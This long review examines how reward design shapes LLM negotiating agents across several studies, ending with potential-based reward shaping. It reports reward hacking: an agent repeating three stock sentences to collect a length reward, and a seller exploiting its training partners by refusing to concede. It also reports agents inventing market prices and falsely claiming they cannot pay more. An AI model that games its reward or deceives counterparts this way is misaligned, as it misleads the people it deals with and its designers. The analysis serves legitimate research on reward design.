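Liu and colleagues argue that in the last phase the buyer had learned to persuade the seller to lower its price, but the evidence for this is thin. They did not test the same bids with plainer wording, so the buyer may only have learned which sequence of bids this seller accepts. They also report that talks grew longer in this phase, which would be consistent with persuasion over more turns. However, their breakdown by scenario shows that, where a deal was possible, talks were longest around update 20 and later settled at a lower level.

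In the cologne example, the seller's cost is $23.24 and the buyer's budget is $56. The untrained buyer bids $50. When the seller refuses, the buyer offers $56 and says this is its maximum. The seller accepts, and the buyer's reward is 0. The trained buyer opens at $10. The seller replies that it can't go below $30, then refuses a bid of $25 and asks for $35. The buyer bids $30, claims it can't go higher, and gets the cologne, earning a reward of 0.79.

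After the first refusal, the trained buyer wrote in its private notes that it would try $28 next if the seller turned down $25. It instead bid $30, the minimum the seller had named earlier. This looks like a response to the seller, but a single transcript can't show whether the buyer would have bid $30 anyway.

### What the buyer did with other sellers

Where a deal was possible, the average reward rose from 0.024 to 0.826 over training. Where the seller's cost exceeded the buyer's budget, it rose from −0.438 to nearly 0, the best result available. Liu and colleagues interpret the second change as the buyer learning to walk away from impossible deals. However, a buyer that never bid above its budget would have done just as well without recognising that a deal was impossible, because the seller could not sell below cost and running out of rounds also earned 0.

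The researchers then tested the buyer on 128 new products. One test used the same kind of seller as in training, and another used OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which the buyer had not trained against. In three more tests, they told the original seller model to beg, insult the buyer or refuse almost everything.

| Seller | Deals | Average reward | Buyer's share of the surplus in each deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begging | 76.6% | 0.70 | about 91% |
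| Same as in training | 92.0% | 0.77 | 84% |
| Insulting | 73.2% | 0.50 | about 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | 0.41 | about 54% |
| Unyielding | 40.0% | 0.12 | about 33% |

(The approximate shares come from dividing the published average over all talks by the deal rate.)

The training carried over to new sellers. The untrained buyer's average reward was negative with all four of them, and it reached a deal in fewer than 1 percent of its talks with the unyielding one. GPT-5.4, playing the buyer against a copy of itself, reached a deal in 91.4 percent of its talks, more than the trained buyer, but its average reward was only 0.18.

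In the last column, the buyer takes most from the sellers who beg and least from those who won't budge. It may be adjusting to its opponent, but a buyer that raised its bids on a fixed schedule would produce a similar pattern. Liu and colleagues tracked the opening bid as a fraction of the budget throughout training but did not measure how later bids depended on the seller's moves.

### A seller that keeps asking for the list price

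Some of the same researchers then reversed the roles. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, trained a 30-billion-parameter seller to negotiate with three buyers at once, all of them frozen copies of the tough buyer from the earlier experiment. The seller could send seven messages in total and no more than three to any one buyer, so it had to decide where to spend them. Its reward was

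R = min(1, (P − C) / (L − C))

where P is the agreed price, C is the seller's cost and L is the public list price. As before, no deal earned 0 and breaking the rules, for example by offering to sell below cost, earned −1.

This seller also changed in stages. Within 12 updates, it stopped offering to sell below cost. It then learned to close more deals at prices close to cost, and began to charge much more only after about update 30. By the end of training, its average reward on new products was 0.580, compared with −0.151 for the untrained model. It made 99.5 percent of its sales to the buyer with the largest budget, even though it could not identify that buyer from the opening bids.

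Liu and colleagues credit this to probing, meaning that the seller works out from the replies who can pay most. But a stubborn seller could get the same result without working that out. In these tests, the middle buyer's budget was never more than 80 percent of the list price, while the richest buyer could always pay the full list price. Any seller that held out for more than 80 percent could therefore sell only to the richest buyer.

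In the published transcript, the seller is rigid about price but responsive in choosing which buyer to talk to. The product is a stroller caddy with a cost of $18.75 and a list price of $34.99. The seller asks each of the three buyers in turn for $34.99, telling the first that it cannot accept less. One buyer raises its bid from $10.45 to $18 and then to $32.50, and the seller accepts. The seller never changes its asking price, but it returns to the buyer who raised its bid and leaves the other two alone.

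A harder test had nine messages and five buyers with random budgets, some of them from other stages of the buyer's training. The seller took 77 percent of the possible surplus in each deal, up from 70 percent before, but closed only 70.7 percent of its talks. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model used for comparison, closed 95.1 percent but had a lower average reward, 0.400 compared with the seller's 0.540. With these budgets, no buyer can afford the list price in about a third of cases (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A seller that rarely gives discounts would fail about that often, although some of the failures could have had other causes. *Learning to Sell* (2026) extends this kind of reward to a seller with several products, also using a 30-billion-parameter model.

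### Models that became softer

Bergemann and colleagues used a similar price game but gave their models a different start. They first trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, to imitate negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1. Then they applied reinforcement learning, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the frozen partner and the trainee randomly assigned to buy or sell. The seller always names the first price, and the talks last up to ten rounds. The reward is

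R = 0.5 · parsing + 0.5 · execution + 0.5 · consistency + utility

and each part ranges from 0 to 1. The first two reward the model for writing commands that the negotiation program can read and run. Utility is the share of the surplus the model wins, or 0 if there is no deal.

The consistency part of the reward reflects the designers' own view of good bargaining, even though the model receives the whole reward at the end. The model loses half of this part for accepting a deal worse than one it has already refused, and the other half for proposing terms worse than those its partner has already refused. The reward therefore depends partly on how the model bargained during the talks.

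Bergemann and colleagues tested each stage with GPT-4.1 and with o3-mini, another OpenAI model, which the trainees had not met. These are the clearest changes:

| Model and measure | Test partner | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B seller, possible deals closed | GPT-4.1 | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| 14B seller, possible deals closed | o3-mini | 94.5% | 41.0% | 95.5% |
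| 8B buyer, share of surplus in deals | GPT-4.1 | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| 8B buyer, share of surplus in deals | o3-mini | 11.2% | 36.1% | 11.6% |
| 8B seller, sales at a loss when no good deal existed | GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| 8B seller, sales at a loss when no good deal existed | o3-mini | 4.0% | 0.25% | 6.5% |

Imitation made the models selective. They won much better terms, but the 14B seller walked away from more than half of the deals it could have made. Reinforcement learning restored the lost deals, but the models no longer won better terms.

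Bergemann and colleagues conclude that the reward pushed the models to close deals and gave them no reason to avoid bad ones. A model earns 1.5 points for writing its commands correctly and bargaining consistently, before utility is added. Utility adds nothing whether the model walks away from a bad deal or accepts one that loses money, so both choices earn 1.5, while a profitable deal always earns more.

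This explains the sales at a loss, but it is less convincing for the lost surplus. The reward counted surplus directly, so a model that gave up surplus without closing many more deals lowered its own utility. The 8B buyer did this. After imitation, it closed 69.8 percent of possible deals with GPT-4.1 and won 40.8 percent of the surplus in them, which averages to about 28 percent over all its talks. After reinforcement learning, it would have averaged at most 20.4 percent even if it had closed every deal.

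Training had therefore made the buyer worse at something it was rewarded for. It may have gained more reward from well-formed commands, which were worth up to 1 point, as much as utility. Or the training may not have worked well, since it ran for at most 200 updates. In either case, a better optimiser might have found a tougher style under the same reward.

The 14B seller's change, on the other hand, was an improvement. After imitation training, it held out for better terms and lost too many deals as a result. Bergemann and colleagues report that imitation-trained sellers took between 51 and 68 percent of the surplus across price ranges, so with half its deals lost, this one averaged at most 34 percent over all its talks with GPT-4.1. The untrained model had averaged 38 percent, and the final model averaged 40 percent.

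The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained also earned nothing for walking away, but it became tougher, so the value of no deal cannot explain the softening by itself. Unlike the agent that softened, their buyer had not been through an imitation stage and began with bids close to its budget, so it had a lot to gain from bidding lower. Their reward also gave negative scores to deals that lost money, and the negotiating partners were different. The two experiments can't show which of these differences mattered most.

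Reinforcement learning also undid an improvement in how well the buyers adapted to different products. Before imitation, their share of the surplus differed by 15 to 25 percentage points between the cheapest and most expensive fifths of products. Imitation narrowed the gap to 7 to 9 points, and reinforcement learning restored the original gap. On the cheapest products, the 8B buyer's share with o3-mini rose from 1.8 to 31.5 percent after imitation, then fell back after reinforcement learning. These figures don't measure how well a model adapts to its partner. The researchers measured opening offers and concession rates for five commercial models, but they analysed their trained models mainly through deals, surplus and bad agreements. Those results show that the trained models became softer, but not whether they became more or less responsive.

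### Four sellers with the same reward

Tabacof and Joglekar moved from a single price to whole contracts. Their sellers negotiate 7 to 10 terms at once. Three to five of these, such as price, are distributive, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss. The rest are integrative, so both sides can gain by trading concessions (logrolling). The seller always speaks first, and the talks last up to 12 rounds.

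They trained four sizes of Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, with the reward

r = outcome − 0.05 · m − 0.05 · max(0, n − 9) / 3

The outcome is the seller's utility if there is a deal, from 0 for its worst possible contract to 1 for its best, and −0.3 if there is no deal. The variable m is the share of the seller's turns that the program could not read, and n is the number of rounds. For example, a deal worth 0.6 in round 12, with no unreadable turns, earns 0.55. Tabacof and Joglekar left out turn-level rewards because they did not want to build in a bargaining strategy.

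The training buyers were two frozen OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. The test buyers were OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Every version of every seller faced the same 1,152 negotiations, half with each test buyer. The researchers trained each size of seller at two learning rates, or step sizes, and gave the higher rate about half as many updates. The table shows the average outcome and the share of negotiations in which the seller named specific terms in its first message.

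| Size | Outcome, untrained | Outcome, standard rate | Outcome, tripled rate | Opens with terms, untrained | Opens with terms, standard rate | Opens with terms, tripled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3B | 0.422 | 0.424 | 0.460 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 4.5B | 0.429 | 0.453 | 0.518 | 4.4% | 4.4% | 20.7% |
| 12B | 0.525 | 0.588 | 0.601 | 2.4% | 35.8% | 76.6% |
| 31B | 0.542 | 0.620 | 0.623 | 26.0% | 75.4% | 99.7% |

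At the standard rate, the gain over the untrained model rises from 0.001 at 2.3 billion parameters to 0.078 at 31 billion. The 0.001 gain could be chance, but the smallest model was able to learn more at the tripled rate, where it gained 0.037. Tabacof and Joglekar don't claim a general law about size, because they trained each version only once and the two smaller models have a different architecture from the two larger ones.

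The larger sellers developed a recognisable style. At the tripled rate, the 31B seller opened almost every negotiation with specific terms, 6.2 on average, despite instructions to begin conversationally. These openings would have been worth 0.757 to the seller if the buyer had accepted them unchanged. The final deals were worth 0.135 less, so the seller made concessions, but this average doesn't show whether it adapted them to each buyer or made the same ones to everyone.

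Models can also improve without opening with terms in most negotiations. The 4.5B seller gained the most at the tripled rate, 0.089, while opening with terms in about a fifth of its negotiations. The researchers chose this measure after seeing the results, and they did not test whether the openings caused any of the gains.

Distributive terms accounted for 75 to 81 percent of the two larger sellers' gains. At the standard rate, the 31B seller gained 0.062 points on these terms and only 0.016 on integrative terms, while the buyer lost 0.072. The seller had mainly learned to take a larger share for itself. At the tripled rate, its gains on both kinds of term were nearly the same, but the buyer lost only 0.039, so their combined result improved. The final score could therefore reward some joint improvement even though it didn't count the buyer's points.

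The style may not carry over well to new subjects. Tabacof and Joglekar left used-car negotiations out of training, and the 31B seller gained only 0.008 on them at the standard rate and 0.006 at the tripled rate. With 128 car negotiations per version, these results are compatible with a modest gain or with none.

### Repeated words and repeated demands

At the tripled learning rate, the 31B seller began 30.3 percent of its turns with the same three words, compared with 14.4 percent at the standard rate. This measures only repeated wording, which is different from rigid bargaining. The seller closed every deal, did equally well with both test buyers, and needed an average of 7.3 turns instead of 10.7. The 12B sellers were even more repetitive, at 37.6 and 39.6 percent, so the higher learning rate isn't the only cause of repetition.

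Tabacof and Joglekar found a more worrying pattern when they trained a 2.3B seller at ten times the standard rate. Its average outcome rose by 0.050. The outcome rose by 0.112 with GPT-5.6-Terra, which belongs to the same model family as the training buyers, but fell by 0.012 with Claude Sonnet 5, a drop that could be due to chance. Over half of this seller's turns began with "I appreciate", and 91.6 percent contained stray fragments of code.

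In its failed talks, this seller repeated one refusal for all 12 of its turns and conceded nothing. That is much closer to rigid bargaining than a favourite opening phrase, and the penalty for no deal did not prevent it. The seller closed 87.6 percent of its talks, down from 93.9 percent before training, and its deals were worth 0.582 on average, up from 0.469. Its average outcome was

0.876 × 0.582 − 0.124 × 0.3 ≈ 0.473

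The trained model lost about 0.037 points on average to failed talks, compared with 0.018 for the untrained model. It gained far more than that difference by getting better terms from buyers who gave in.

The same 2.3B model, trained on the same reward with the same buyers at the tripled learning rate, had none of these problems. It closed 94.8 percent of its talks and got similar results with both test buyers. The stubborn style therefore depended on the learning rate as well as the reward, although the difference could be due to chance because there was only one run at each rate. Tabacof and Joglekar see the stubborn seller as exploiting its training partners, because refusing to concede worked with OpenAI's models but did not help with Anthropic's.

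### How well would a fixed offer do?

Comparing these sellers with a script that cannot respond to buyers would be a simple way to find out how much the sellers gain by responding. Tabacof and Joglekar acknowledge that they did not run this comparison, and suggest using a seller that makes a fixed offer and waits for the buyer to accept.

Their figures indicate how successful such a script would need to be. Suppose it always made an offer worth 0.757 to itself, the average value of the 31B seller's openings at the tripled rate, and repeated it until the buyer accepted or the talks ran out. If a fraction p of buyers gave in, its average outcome would be

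0.757p − 0.3(1 − p)

This equals the trained seller's 0.623 when p is about 0.87. If the buyers accepted a script's offers more often than that, the script would beat the trained seller while ignoring everything the buyers said. They might accept that often, since they are instructed to prefer any acceptable deal to none.

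## Can the final score be repaired without rewarding single turns?

Tabacof and Joglekar avoided turn-level rewards so as not to build in a bargaining strategy. Designers who do the same can still change what counts toward the final reward, starting with what the agent receives when it walks away without a deal.

### The price of "no deal"

Suppose a seller's cost is $50. Its reward for a sale is its profit divided by $50, so selling at $60 earns 0.2. Half of its buyers will pay $60, and the other half will pay at most $40. The table compares a careless seller, which accepts any final offer, with a careful one, which refuses to sell at a loss.

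| Rule | Walking away | Selling at $40 | Selling at $60 | Careless seller's average | Careful seller's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for no deal and for a loss | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Fixed penalty for no deal | −0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.05 |
| Negative reward for a loss | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |

When no deal and a loss both earn zero, the careful seller gains nothing by checking offers against its cost, so any small advantage to closing makes the careless seller score higher. With a bonus of 0.05 per sale, the careless seller averages 0.15 and the careful one 0.125. A penalty for long talks, like the one Tabacof and Joglekar used, has a similar effect, even if unintended, because accepting a bad offer ends the talk sooner.

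A fixed penalty for no deal makes the problem worse unless a profitable deal is always possible. A negative reward for losses puts the careful seller ahead with or without the bonus, although the bonus makes any sale above $47.50 worthwhile.

Under any reward rule, the agent does best by accepting any deal that earns more than walking away. The designer should therefore reward walking away the same as a deal exactly at the reservation value. If the seller has another buyer who will pay $60, walking away should earn 0.2, the same as a $60 deal. This follows the idea of the BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement), which the Harvard Program on Negotiation traces to *Getting to Yes* by Roger Fisher, William Ury and Bruce Patton.

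The training that made Bergemann and colleagues' models much less selective gave zero utility to both walking away and selling at a loss, although their formal definition of the game assigns minus infinity to a sale below cost. They suggest adding an explicit penalty, or training the model to respect its limit before rewarding its share of the surplus, but have tested neither. Their 14B seller had the same reward but sold at a loss in at most 0.25 percent of the impossible negotiations, before and after training, so the reward was not the only cause of such sales.

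The Amazon buyer that Liu and colleagues trained lost reward for overpaying and learned to avoid impossible deals. A designer can also state the rule in the prompt. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu and colleagues tell the agent that no deal earns 0, which is "still better than accepting a negative payoff".

### Three final rewards and the styles they produced

A heavy penalty for no deal doesn't necessarily make an agent flexible. He et al. set the penalty at −1 in their Craigslist experiments, and the agent they trained on utility still learned to insist on its offer.

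They also trained agents on their fairness and length rewards. Each agent practised for 5,000 dialogues against a frozen imitation model. The agent chose only a coarse move, such as "propose $150", and a program then retrieved a suitable sentence from human dialogues. The table shows how the agents did when they haggled with people. Utility is 1 at the agent's ideal price and 0 at the midpoint.

| Agent | Deals | Agent's utility | Dialogue length | Human-likeness (1 to 5) |
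|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 84% | 0.06 | 14.0 | 3.3 |
| Utility reward | 22% | 1.00 | 6.7 | 2.8 |
| Fairness reward | 68% | −0.28 | 7.1 | 3.0 |
| Length reward | 40% | 0.89 | 11.8 | 3.0 |
| Imitation with a handwritten price rule | 75% | 0.23 | 11.4 | 3.6 |

The utility figures evidently leave out failed talks, since an agent that closed 22 percent of its talks could hardly average 1.00 otherwise. If each failure counts as −1, as in training, the agent with the utility reward averaged −0.56 with people and the imitation agent about −0.11, so training had made the agent worse on the measure it was trained to maximize. He and colleagues blame the practice partner, which often agreed after a few turns of insistence, whereas people got annoyed.

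The length reward had a less obvious effect. As a buyer, the agent asked more questions than the others (42.4 percent of its utterances, compared with 30.2 percent). It also put off submitting an offer, sometimes even after the two sides had agreed. In one dialogue about a $60 fitness tracker, it asked about the tracker's age and condition, proposed $36 three times, and then formally offered $36, which the seller rejected. This reward does not depend on the price, apart from the penalty for no deal, yet the agent bargained almost as hard as the one trained on utility, presumably because refusing to settle prolongs the conversation.

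An agent that wrote its messages word by word found an easier way to earn the length reward. It used only three stock sentences, repeating them until its partner submitted a price. This shows that a reward given only at the end can also lead to reward hacking.

The fairness reward changed the timing of the agent's offers. As a seller, the agent could not work out the fair price because it did not know the buyer's target, and it tended to wait for the buyer to name a price. In the books-and-balls game, it waited for its partner's offer and sometimes changed its own afterwards, while the other agents often insisted on one offer.

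He et al. conclude that the agents optimised their rewards, but the behaviour they learned with a frozen partner did not always work with people. On Craigslist, the length-trained agent had shorter dialogues than the imitation agent, and the fairness-trained agent left a wider gap between the two sides' utilities.

The best balance of deals and price came from a handwritten rule. The agent chose its type of move by imitation, but when it made a counter-offer, it offered the midpoint between the two sides' latest prices, so if the partner conceded $6, the agent's next offer moved by $3. The agent was responsive because He and colleagues had written the response into it, which is the kind of intervention that defenders of the final score want to avoid.

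### A language model as the judge of style

A designer who wants a particular style may find it easier to show examples than to write a formula. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3 as the judge. The prompt described the books-and-balls game and gave three sample negotiations, each labelled yes or no for whether the agent had shown the desired style, with a short explanation. It then gave the result of a new negotiation and asked whether the agent had shown that style. The agent's reward was 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, instead of the points it scored in the game.

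The researchers trained agents in four styles against the same fixed partner. They checked the results against precise definitions that they did not show to GPT-3. By these definitions, a "versatile" agent never makes the same proposal twice, a "stubborn" one repeats its proposal, a "competitive" one scores more than its partner, and a "push-over" scores less.

| Style | Agent's lead in points | Unique utterances | Deals |
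|---|---|---|---|
| Versatile | 0.17 | 99% | 98% |
| Push-over | −2.95 | 82% | 100% |
| Competitive | 2.92 | 74% | 88% |
| Stubborn | 1.36 | 52% | 82% |

Because the partner was the same throughout and every reward came at the end, the large difference in repetition between the versatile and stubborn agents is good evidence that a final reward can discourage an agent from repeating itself. GPT-3's verdicts matched the definitions about 90 percent of the time. Agents trained on those verdicts showed the intended style in 80 percent of cases, compared with 84 percent for agents trained directly on the definitions.

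But an agent can be "versatile" in this sense without responding to its partner. It could fully meet the definition by working through a fixed list of different proposals.

In a pilot study, ten people each picked a style and labelled three negotiations as examples. They rated the agent trained on their labels 3.72 out of 5 for matching the style, and an agent trained on the opposite labels 1.56. Four people picked styles such as polite or compromising, two picked versatile, and four picked styles such as stubborn or ambitious. Some people evidently want a stubborn agent, so a designer who trains every agent not to be stubborn is making that choice for the user.

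### Weights taken from human choices

Another way to avoid imposing the designer's taste is to ask people which negotiations they prefer. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, showed 180 crowdworkers pairs of dialogues between language models and asked which was better. They fitted a buyer's score to the answers:

MERIT = 1.01 · CS + 0.88 · NP + 1.10 · AR

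Consumer surplus (CS) is the buyer's share of the gap between its budget and the seller's cost. Negotiation power (NP) is the price drop from the seller's first ask, divided by the gap between that ask and the seller's cost. Acquisition ratio (AR) measures how similar the purchase is to what the buyer wanted, using a language model's numerical representations of the two products. The weights come from a Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer one dialogue to another depends on the difference between their scores.

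Suppose a buyer with a budget of $500 wants a camera that cost the seller $350. The seller asks $550 and they settle on $450. Then CS is 50/150, or 0.33, and NP is 100/200, or 0.5. AR is 1 because the buyer got the right camera, and the total is 1.88. Given one preferred and one rejected dialogue, MERIT ranks the preferred one first 80 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for profit alone and 50 percent for random ranking.

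Oh and colleagues did not train an agent on MERIT by reinforcement learning, and doing so would require care. For a single product, CS and NP both rise linearly as the price falls, so MERIT ranks prices exactly as profit does. The acquisition ratio, the term that captures human preferences, adds 1.10 for buying the right product at any price. Failed talks appear to score 0, judging by the very low averages of buyers that rarely closed. A buyer trained on MERIT would therefore score higher by paying $550, $50 over its budget, than by walking away. Unless the designer added a penalty for exceeding the budget, the acquisition ratio would act as a very large bonus for closing.

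They instead put the formula into the buyer's prompt. Six models buying a single product from a DeepSeek-V3.2 seller averaged 1.58 with ordinary prompts and 1.75 with MERIT prompts, at almost the same deal rate. They also trained a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, to imitate dialogues that people had preferred. This barely changed its score with one product (from 1.325 to 1.332) but raised it from 0.986 to 1.459 with several.

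Their experiments also include a buyer that cannot respond, a comparison that Tabacof and Joglekar lacked. Its bids rise in equal steps from 50 to 100 percent of its budget. In the same single-product tests, it closed only 36 percent of its talks and averaged 1.00. But with two of the six models writing its messages, it outscored the MERIT prompts, by 2.12 to 2.00 with Gemini 3 Flash and by 1.86 to 1.78 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A rigid buyer can score well on average even when it fails to close a quarter or a third of its deals.

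### Scoring a deal against what was possible

Six points in the books-and-balls game may be a very good result or a poor one, depending on how much the two players' interests conflict. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) account for this in the final reward. They call their method SocialRL, a name that a different paper from September 2026 also uses.

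They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, on six tasks. Two were the books-and-balls game and Craigslist haggling. In CaSiNo, two campers divide food, water and firewood. In Job Interview, a worker and a recruiter settle five terms of employment. Calendar involves arranging a meeting, and Marketplace involves buying from a seller with a secret minimum price. All rewards came at the end and ranged from 0 to 1.

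In the two item games and Job Interview, the reward is

r = [σ((z − m)/0.2) − σ(−m/0.2)] / [σ((1 − m)/0.2) − σ(−m/0.2)]

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve. The variable z is the agent's share of the maximum points, and m is a reference point for the scenario. The curve is steepest at m, so small differences around the reference point matter most. In the item games, m is the most the agent could get from a deal that is both Pareto optimal and envy-free, meaning that neither player would rather have the other's items. In Job Interview, it comes from the deal that is best for whichever side does worse.

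In the example with three books, one hat and two balls, the agent could take all the books and balls for 10 points. The partner, with the hat, would score 6 and would not want to swap, so m is 1. Now suppose instead that both players value two books at 1 point each, two hats at 2 and two balls at 2. Only an even split is free of envy, so m is 0.5. The same points then earn quite different rewards:

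| Agent's points | Reward when interests are compatible (m = 1) | Reward when interests conflict (m = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |

Hua and colleagues point out that the new reward never changes the ranking of deals within a scenario. It does change which risks are worth taking. Suppose the agent can accept 6 points or hold out for an even chance of 8 points or no deal. With plain points, it should accept, because holding out is worth 4 on average. With the new reward, it should still accept when interests conflict (an average reward of 0.64 for accepting against 0.44 for holding out), but it should hold out when they are compatible (0.23 against 0.27). The new reward therefore affects whether a deal happens as well as how the program scores it.

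The researchers used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that compares each reward with a second network's forecast. On the two price tasks, they first trained the model to imitate examples. Without this step, the model almost never opened below its target price on Craigslist, so reinforcement learning had few low openings to reinforce.

| Task | Untrained | Trained on this task | GPT-5.2 |
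|---|---|---|---|
| Books and balls | 0.583 | 0.656 | 0.663 |
| CaSiNo | 0.476 | 0.503 | 0.488 |
| Craigslist | 0.318 | 0.583 | 0.577 |
| Job Interview | 0.479 | 0.594 | 0.579 |
| Calendar | 0.301 | 0.540 | 0.643 |
| Marketplace | 0.174 | 0.838 | 0.727 |

The six trained versions average 0.619, about the same as GPT-5.2 but below the newer GPT-5.5, which scores 0.708. These results don't show that the formula caused the gains, because Hua and colleagues did not train the model on plain points for comparison, and the largest gains came in tasks that don't use the formula.

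Training on one task helped mainly with similar tasks. Training on Craigslist raised the Marketplace score from 0.174 to 0.491, and training on Marketplace raised the Craigslist score from 0.318 to 0.502. Training on Calendar lowered the Craigslist score to 0.167 and the Job Interview score to 0.311. The researchers also trained a model on all six tasks in turn, using the same rewards but two different task orders. It averaged 0.627 with an order chosen to limit these losses and 0.562 with an order chosen to increase them.

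### Firmer, and more selective

The trained models conceded less readily. On Craigslist, a buyer had a target of $209 for an item listed at $275. Before training, it opened at $209 and paid $275. After training, it bid $150 and $165, turned down $250 and paid $190. Its language also became firmer, and some of its arguments cited market prices that it had invented.

In the books-and-balls game, the untrained model often opened sensibly but collapsed after a refusal, or repeated nearly the same proposal until its partner left. The trained model was more likely to reject a poor offer and make a counter-offer. Its talks failed 0.5 percent of the time, compared with 4.5 percent for a version trained by imitation alone. In 2017, training on the final score had the opposite effect and made people walk out more often, but this test involved no people.

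Calendar complicates the argument about scoring no deal at zero. A missed meeting and a meeting at the worst possible time both earn 0, so by that argument the agent has no reason to refuse a bad slot. But Hua and colleagues found that the trained model reached a meeting in 74 percent of talks (against 92 percent for a model trained only on Marketplace) and earned nothing in 35 percent (against 63 percent). If every missed meeting earned 0, the share of talks ending in a meeting that earned 0 fell from about 55 percent to about 9 percent. Accepting such a meeting is equivalent to refusing it only when no better offer can follow, and the agent learned to refuse because doing so early leaves time to find a better slot.

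Marketplace's reward has the same gap, since a buyer that pays more than its limit earns 0, the same as if it had made no deal. The gap matters less there than in Bergemann and colleagues' experiment, because a profitable deal always exists and the trained buyer opens at 36 percent of its limit, down from 96 percent before training.

### Giving the agent a reason to respond

Changing the score for no deal changes which offers an agent should refuse, and adding a judge that scores style can make the agent more or less repetitive. But an agent will learn to respond to its partner only if the best offer under the reward depends on something that the partner's behaviour reveals. The unmodified final score can meet this condition if the training partners differ enough. Some redesigned rewards give the agent a further reason to respond, because the designer computes them from numbers that only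 the partner knows.

The fairness reward used by He and colleagues depends on the buyer's hidden target, so their seller waited to hear a price. The Fehr–Schmidt reward in Chawla and colleagues' experiments also depends on the partner's points. In SocialRL, the reference point depends on the partner's private values, so the agent can tell whether to hold out for 8 points or accept 6 only by learning from its partner how far their interests conflict. With the MERIT formula in its prompt, a Gemini model estimated from the seller's large concession that the seller's cost was about $400, then calculated what a price of $450 would be worth. These results are encouraging, but none of the researchers measured how much an agent's next offer changes when only the partner's concession changes.

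Hua and colleagues also tried to train the model to understand its partner. When they asked the untrained model to write down what its partner wanted and how the partner would react to the next move, its average score on four games fell from 0.454 to 0.353. Training it to imitate GPT-5.2 negotiations that included such notes raised the score to 0.546, compared with 0.500 when the examples had no notes. Models that predicted the partner's next action more accurately also negotiated better, whereas accuracy about the partner's preferences made little difference. However, this method trains the model to imitate individual turns, so it brings back the guidance that a final score was supposed to make unnecessary.

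A judge like the one in *Reward Design with Language Models* could in principle reward responsiveness at the end of a negotiation, but only by comparing pairs of negotiations that differ in whether the partner concedes. In that paper, Kwon and colleagues judged each negotiation separately.

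## What is turn-level shaping, and when does it leave the goal unchanged?

A final reward reaches the agent only after the last turn. Reward shaping adds smaller rewards during the negotiation, so that the agent gets feedback earlier. Designers usually want these rewards to speed up learning without changing the goal, but an agent may learn to collect them instead of pursuing the goal.

Klassen (2016), in lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a bicycle. They rewarded the program for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

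### A bonus for concessions

A bonus for every concession the agent wins can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the value of the partner's standing offer to the agent goes from 2 points to 4, then 3, then 6, and the agent accepts. If each bonus equals the size of the concession, the total is 2 + 3 = 5. Had the offer risen straight from 2 to 6, the total would have been 4. The agent gets a larger bonus when its partner takes back part of a concession and then makes it again. If the partner copies the agent's moves, the agent can provoke this by withdrawing a concession of its own.

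To remove this incentive, the designer can subtract points at the same rate when the partner retreats, and subtract the value of the standing offer when the negotiation ends. The extra rewards then add up to 2 − 1 + 3 − 6 = −2 on the winding path and 4 − 6 = −2 on the direct one. The table adds the points from the deal itself and includes a third path, on which the partner retreats twice.

| Partner's offers | Final deal | Deal plus concession bonus | Deal plus corrected reward |
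|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| 2, 4, 3, 6 | 6 | 11 | 4 |
| 2, 4, 2, 4, 2, 5 | 5 | 12 | 3 |

The worst deal gets the highest total reward when the concession bonus is included, but the corrected reward ranks the three paths in the same order as the final score alone.

### Why the extra rewards cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this correction works in general. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that gives every state a number. In the example, Φ is the value of the partner's standing offer. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

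F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the agent's discount per turn. Over a negotiation of N turns, these rewards add up to

Σₜ γ^t · [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γ^N · Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in between appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent enters the state and a minus sign when it leaves, so it cancels out. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. That amount depends on the starting state, not on the agent's actions, so it changes the total reward of every negotiating strategy equally. Likewise, from any state s, shaping lowers the value of every possible move by Φ(s), so the best move stays the same.

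Ng and colleagues also showed that, without further assumptions about the task, no other form of shaping reward has this guarantee. Any other form will change the best policy in some tasks, though it may be harmless in others.

The potential gives the agent earlier feedback. On the winding path, the final score alone gives rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 6 over the four turns. With the potential added, the agent receives 2, −1, 3 and 0, so it learns immediately that a loss followed its second turn. If it walks away from the last offer instead of accepting, its final reward is −6.

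According to Klassen, the ideal potential is the score the agent can expect from each state if it plays as well as possible. The standing offer is a rough substitute that leaves out how much further the partner might move. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, adding a potential has the same effect as changing the starting estimates of each state's value. For these algorithms, the designer's opinion of each state serves as a first guess that the agent can correct with experience.

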